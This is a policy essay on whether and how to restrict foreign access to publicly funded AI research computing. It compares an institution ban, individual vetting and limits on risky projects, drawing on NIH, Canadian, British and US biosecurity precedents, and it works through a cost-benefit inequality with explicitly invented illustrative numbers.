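| Individual vetting | Officials check each applicant's background | A government department | Delays | Send someone with a clean record |
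| Open, with limits on risky projects | A few project types face limits on models, data and outputs | Project leaders, universities and an outside panel | Expert reviewers and secure handling | Leave the risky part off the form |

Governments already use versions of the last four in other parts of science. In the four precedents below, none excludes people on citizenship alone.

### Rules about institutions

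Researchers need NIH's permission to use its databases on people's genes and illnesses. On 4 April 2025, NIH closed these databases to institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). The ban covers 21 databases (University of Marburg, *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH*, 2025). It also covers AnVIL, a cloud platform for analysing genetic data and so the closest thing here to a shared computer (Yicai Global, *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects*). An NIH spokesperson said projects already under way would end too (Fierce Biotech, *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*).

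The ban depends on where someone works, so a Chinese postdoc in Ohio keeps access and an American employed in Shanghai loses it. That makes the rule quick to apply, but the notice gives no example of a foreign institution misusing the data, so outsiders can't tell what the ban prevented. A ban like this also works better for medical records than it would for computing, because people who lose access to a patient database can't easily find the same patients elsewhere, while those who lose an account on a public computer can rent chips.

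Canada has a narrower rule. Since May 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*, its federal funders have refused a grant only when the project aims to advance a listed sensitive technology and someone on the team has ties to, or support from, a listed organisation connected to a foreign military or security service. A Canadian botanist can therefore keep a partner at a listed university, but an alignment researcher may not be able to, because AI is on the technology list. It is debatable, though, whether a study of why chatbots flatter people "aims to advance" AI.

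The annual report had no results yet for this policy, but it did for older guidelines on partnerships with companies, under which officials judge each case. Between July 2021 and March 2023 the guidelines applied to 1,739 applications, and funders refused 32 of them on security grounds. In the following year they refused 4 out of 1,140. Applicants had become better at identifying risks, which probably explains part of the fall, but some may have stopped proposing anything doubtful. The reviews were slow. The main science funder met its deadline for 74% of ordinary decisions but only 14% of those sent to security officials.

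Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* found no drop in the number of researchers applying. That count would miss partnerships that researchers gave up before applying. At a June 2025 conference, participants described colleagues who avoided working with Chinese partners altogether or hiring graduates of named universities, though the federal policy allowed both. This account, in UBC's *2025 Research Security Conference Final Report*, comes from the organisers' handwritten notes, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

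Lists also take more work than they seem to. University of Calgary staff compiled reports on 852 possible partners and other entities in one year, according to the university's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report*. The obvious way to evade the Canadian policy is to describe a sensitive project as an ordinary one. To catch this, funders check a random sample of grants, as UBC (2025) tells its researchers.

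### Vetting people one at a time

Britain's Foreign Office runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which vets foreign postgraduates and researchers in subjects with possible military uses before they can apply for a visa. Nationality determines who needs ATAS clearance, but officials decide each case separately.

Refusals were once very rare, with 13 in 2016 and 128 in 2020, but they rose to 1,104 among some 50,000 applicants in 2022, according to Technology Times' *Scientists, students entry to UK refused amid China crackdown* (2023). Part of the rise came from extending the scheme to researchers in 2021. By 2024 officials were refusing about 3% of applicants, as Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026) reported. Nobody outside government can judge whether those refusals were right. Ministers will not publish approvals and refusals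 for Chinese citizens, citing national security in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

Most applicants get an answer within 30 working days. Of 33,945 applications between January and mid-November 2025, 670 took longer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). But late decisions can do a lot of damage, because grants and courses have fixed start dates. The MP Wendy Chamberlain described delays of up to six months in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026). Delays affected the start dates of a tenth of the vetted students at the University of St Andrews. Elsewhere, recruits went to other countries, and large companies pulled out of university projects because they could not wait.

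A computing programme could probably vet its users with less disruption. If NAIRR's roughly 600 teams had five members each, officials would need to check 3,000 people, less than a tenth of the British caseload. They could finish most checks while NAIRR's reviewers assess the project.

Deciding whom to vet would be harder. According to Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays*, one professor complained that ATAS covers computer science but not statistics. Plenty of AI researchers could work in either department. Vetting also gives different results from lists. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, found hundreds of scientists in sensitive fields at British universities whose ties to military-linked Chinese universities would have barred them from most postgraduate study in America. It did not accuse them of wrongdoing, so the finding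 doesn't show which country judged them correctly.

Any rule that excludes people also has the drawback that they can take their ideas elsewhere. Donovan (2026) makes this argument in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, drawing on experience as a White House official responsible for research security. He gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who built China's missile programme after the United States deported him in the 1950s. Few refused applicants will be as consequential as Qian, but if one moves a project to a Chinese machine, American reviewers can no longer see it, and the researcher may find a more interested sponsor there.

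### Limits on a few kinds of project

The remaining design bases access rules on the research being done. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) applies this approach to federally funded biology. It bans funding for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in specified ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Experiments that might do so need a review by an independent panel, which should finish within 90 days where practicable. Most other research in the United States can go ahead once the lead scientist attests in writing that it is in neither group.

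Universities certify these statements under penalty of law, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also has an institutional rule, which bans funding for research in countries of concern or by listed institutions and individuals abroad.

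Purely computational work is exempt from this review unless it involves an entity of concern. A biologist could train a large model on viral sequences on a public computer without review if the proposal did not include making anything in a laboratory. The exemption therefore covers the case in which a public computer might contribute most to a dangerous project.

There are no results yet. NIH explained in July, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had flagged under notices from 2025 would stay paused until it had written its own rules and the panel existed. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work was ambiguous and that the definitions would inhibit useful research on infectious disease (ASM, 2026). For anyone who copies the approach, a freeze before the review starts can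 set research back far more than the review itself, and a loose definition can extend a rule meant for a few projects to many.

For AI, the list might include large models of biological sequences, attempts to remove safeguards from the strongest models, and tests of the most a model can do in hacking or weapons work. People of any nationality could join such a project. The modified weights would have to stay on the machine, a second person would check files before they left it, and the programme would waive its open-results rule for the test questions. NIH already restricts how researchers may use its controlled data in generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing Security Measures NIH Controlled Access Data*.

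The list would have to be short. NSF handles about 45,000 proposals a year, but its research security staff can closely review only those on quantum information science and some of those on AI and dual-use research, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). Secure handling is also expensive. Donovan cites an estimate by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that restricted buildings and compliance staff could roughly double the cost of a research programme. A locked-down section of an existing computer should cost less.

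The design is also easy to cheat, because a dishonest team could tick the wrong box and hope to escape the audit. If an approved team found something that ought to be secret, NSF could not classify it, because, according to Donovan, nobody there has the authority to classify information as secret.

### Two alignment projects and the Corson criteria

The four criteria the Corson panel set in 1982 offer a way to decide which projects belong on the list. Suppose one team wants to make small open-weight models less sycophantic. Another fine-tunes a strong model to attack the software that runs power stations, to find out how dangerous the model could become if malicious people used it.

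| Corson criterion | Reducing sycophancy | Worst-case hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Moves fast from science to use | Yes | Yes |
| Military use, or a dual-use production technique | Arguably, as a training method | Yes |
| Significant near-term military advantage for an adversary | No | Possibly |
| No source outside the US and equally careful allies | No | No for a downloadable model; perhaps yes for an unreleased one |

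The sycophancy project clearly does not meet the panel's standard, which required all four conditions, so by this standard a researcher from any country could join it. The hacking test does not meet it either if it uses a model that anyone can download, because a Chinese laboratory could run the same test. If an American company lends the team an unreleased model, the hacking test may meet all four conditions.

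The last criterion fits the threat from a rival state better than the threat from a criminal group. A gang without experts gains nothing if engineers in Beijing can repeat the work, but it would gain a lot from a finished copy of the modified model. That is a reason to keep the weights and attack code on the machine even when the project fails the panel's test. The panel's remedies, a nationality bar and manuscript review, would not stop an American team member from copying the files.

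### When a restriction pays

At the National Academies workshop, Tam Dao, who runs research security at Rice University, said there are no mathematical formulas for assessing research security risk. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell proposed asking what adversaries might get, what they could do with it and how well current methods work. Those questions can be arranged as an inequality, even though nobody has reliable answers to put into it. A restriction pays if

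s × f × H > l × V

*H* is the yearly harm from all dangerous diffusion, *s* is the share of that diffusion that passes through shared compute, and *f* is the fraction of that share that the rule stops after people have found substitutes. *V* is the yearly value of all safety work, in the same units as *H*, and *l* is the share of that work lost.

The numbers below are invented to show how the inequality behaves. All three cases set *H* at 100 and *V* at 10.

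| | Nationality ban, little diffusion | Nationality ban, more diffusion | Limits on risky projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share through shared compute (*s*) | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Fraction stopped (*f*) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Safety work lost (*l*) | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Harm prevented | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Value lost | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Does it pay? | No, by a factor of 20 | Yes, by a factor of 2 | Yes, by a factor of 2 |

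In the first case, better enforcement would not make the ban worthwhile. Even if the ban stopped every harmful transfer through public computers, it would prevent 0.1 units of harm, half the loss it causes. The benefit would exceed the loss only if the share *s* were above 2%, which seems unlikely because attackers mostly use downloaded models and resold accounts.

The second case assumes that share and makes the ban slightly more effective, so the ban now does more good than harm. That would reverse if more of the excluded users rented chips or found a willing colleague, and *f* fell below 10%. This is easy to imagine for small jobs, because renting the chips is so cheap.

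The third case returns to the low share. It assumes that a few risky projects account for most of the harmful transfers, and that some of what they produce is hard to get elsewhere. The limits bring a net benefit because they leave nearly all other work unrestricted. Definitions broad enough to push the lost safety work above 0.4% would make the limits a net loss, and microbiologists object to the biology policy because its definitions are too broad. The limits would also stop being worthwhile once an equally capable model was free to download and *f* dropped below 20%. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only some months, so the restrictions on each project should have an expiry date.

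The inequality leaves out staff time, secure equipment and foreign retaliation, all of which count against restriction. It also lumps all safety work together, though losing the only team that studies a problem would do more harm than losing one of twenty teams working on it.

### Rare, severe leaks

The Foreign Office minister Seema Malhotra told MPs in the ATAS debate, "Once sensitive knowledge is shared, it cannot be recovered." If one leak in a thousand does nearly all the damage, an estimate of the average harm based on ordinary leaks will be far too low, and ten or twenty years without a serious leak is only weak evidence that the risk is small. On this view, a government should treat restrictions like insurance and not expect to see a benefit in most years.

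Rare disasters belong in the calculation and can be added to *H*. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that causes a million units of harm would add 100 to the expected harm, doubling it. The nationality ban in the first case would then prevent 0.02 units of harm, still a tenth of its cost. For the ban to break even, the yearly chance of such a leak would have to be about 1 in 500. Most of those leaks would still happen by routes that a rule about public computers doesn't cover.

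Anyone who counts rare disasters when estimating the ban's benefit also has to count them when estimating its cost, because safety research exists partly to prevent them. If the research cut the yearly chance of an equally costly loss-of-control accident by 1 in 100,000, its value would rise from 10 to 20, and the ban's cost would double along with its benefit.

The objection still holds where shared compute is the only route by which a model could leak. If a company lends a university an unreleased model and a copy escapes from the university's machine, no substitute was available elsewhere and nobody can recall the copy. Even a small chance of severe harm could then justify strict limits on downloads, which should apply to American professors and foreign students alike.
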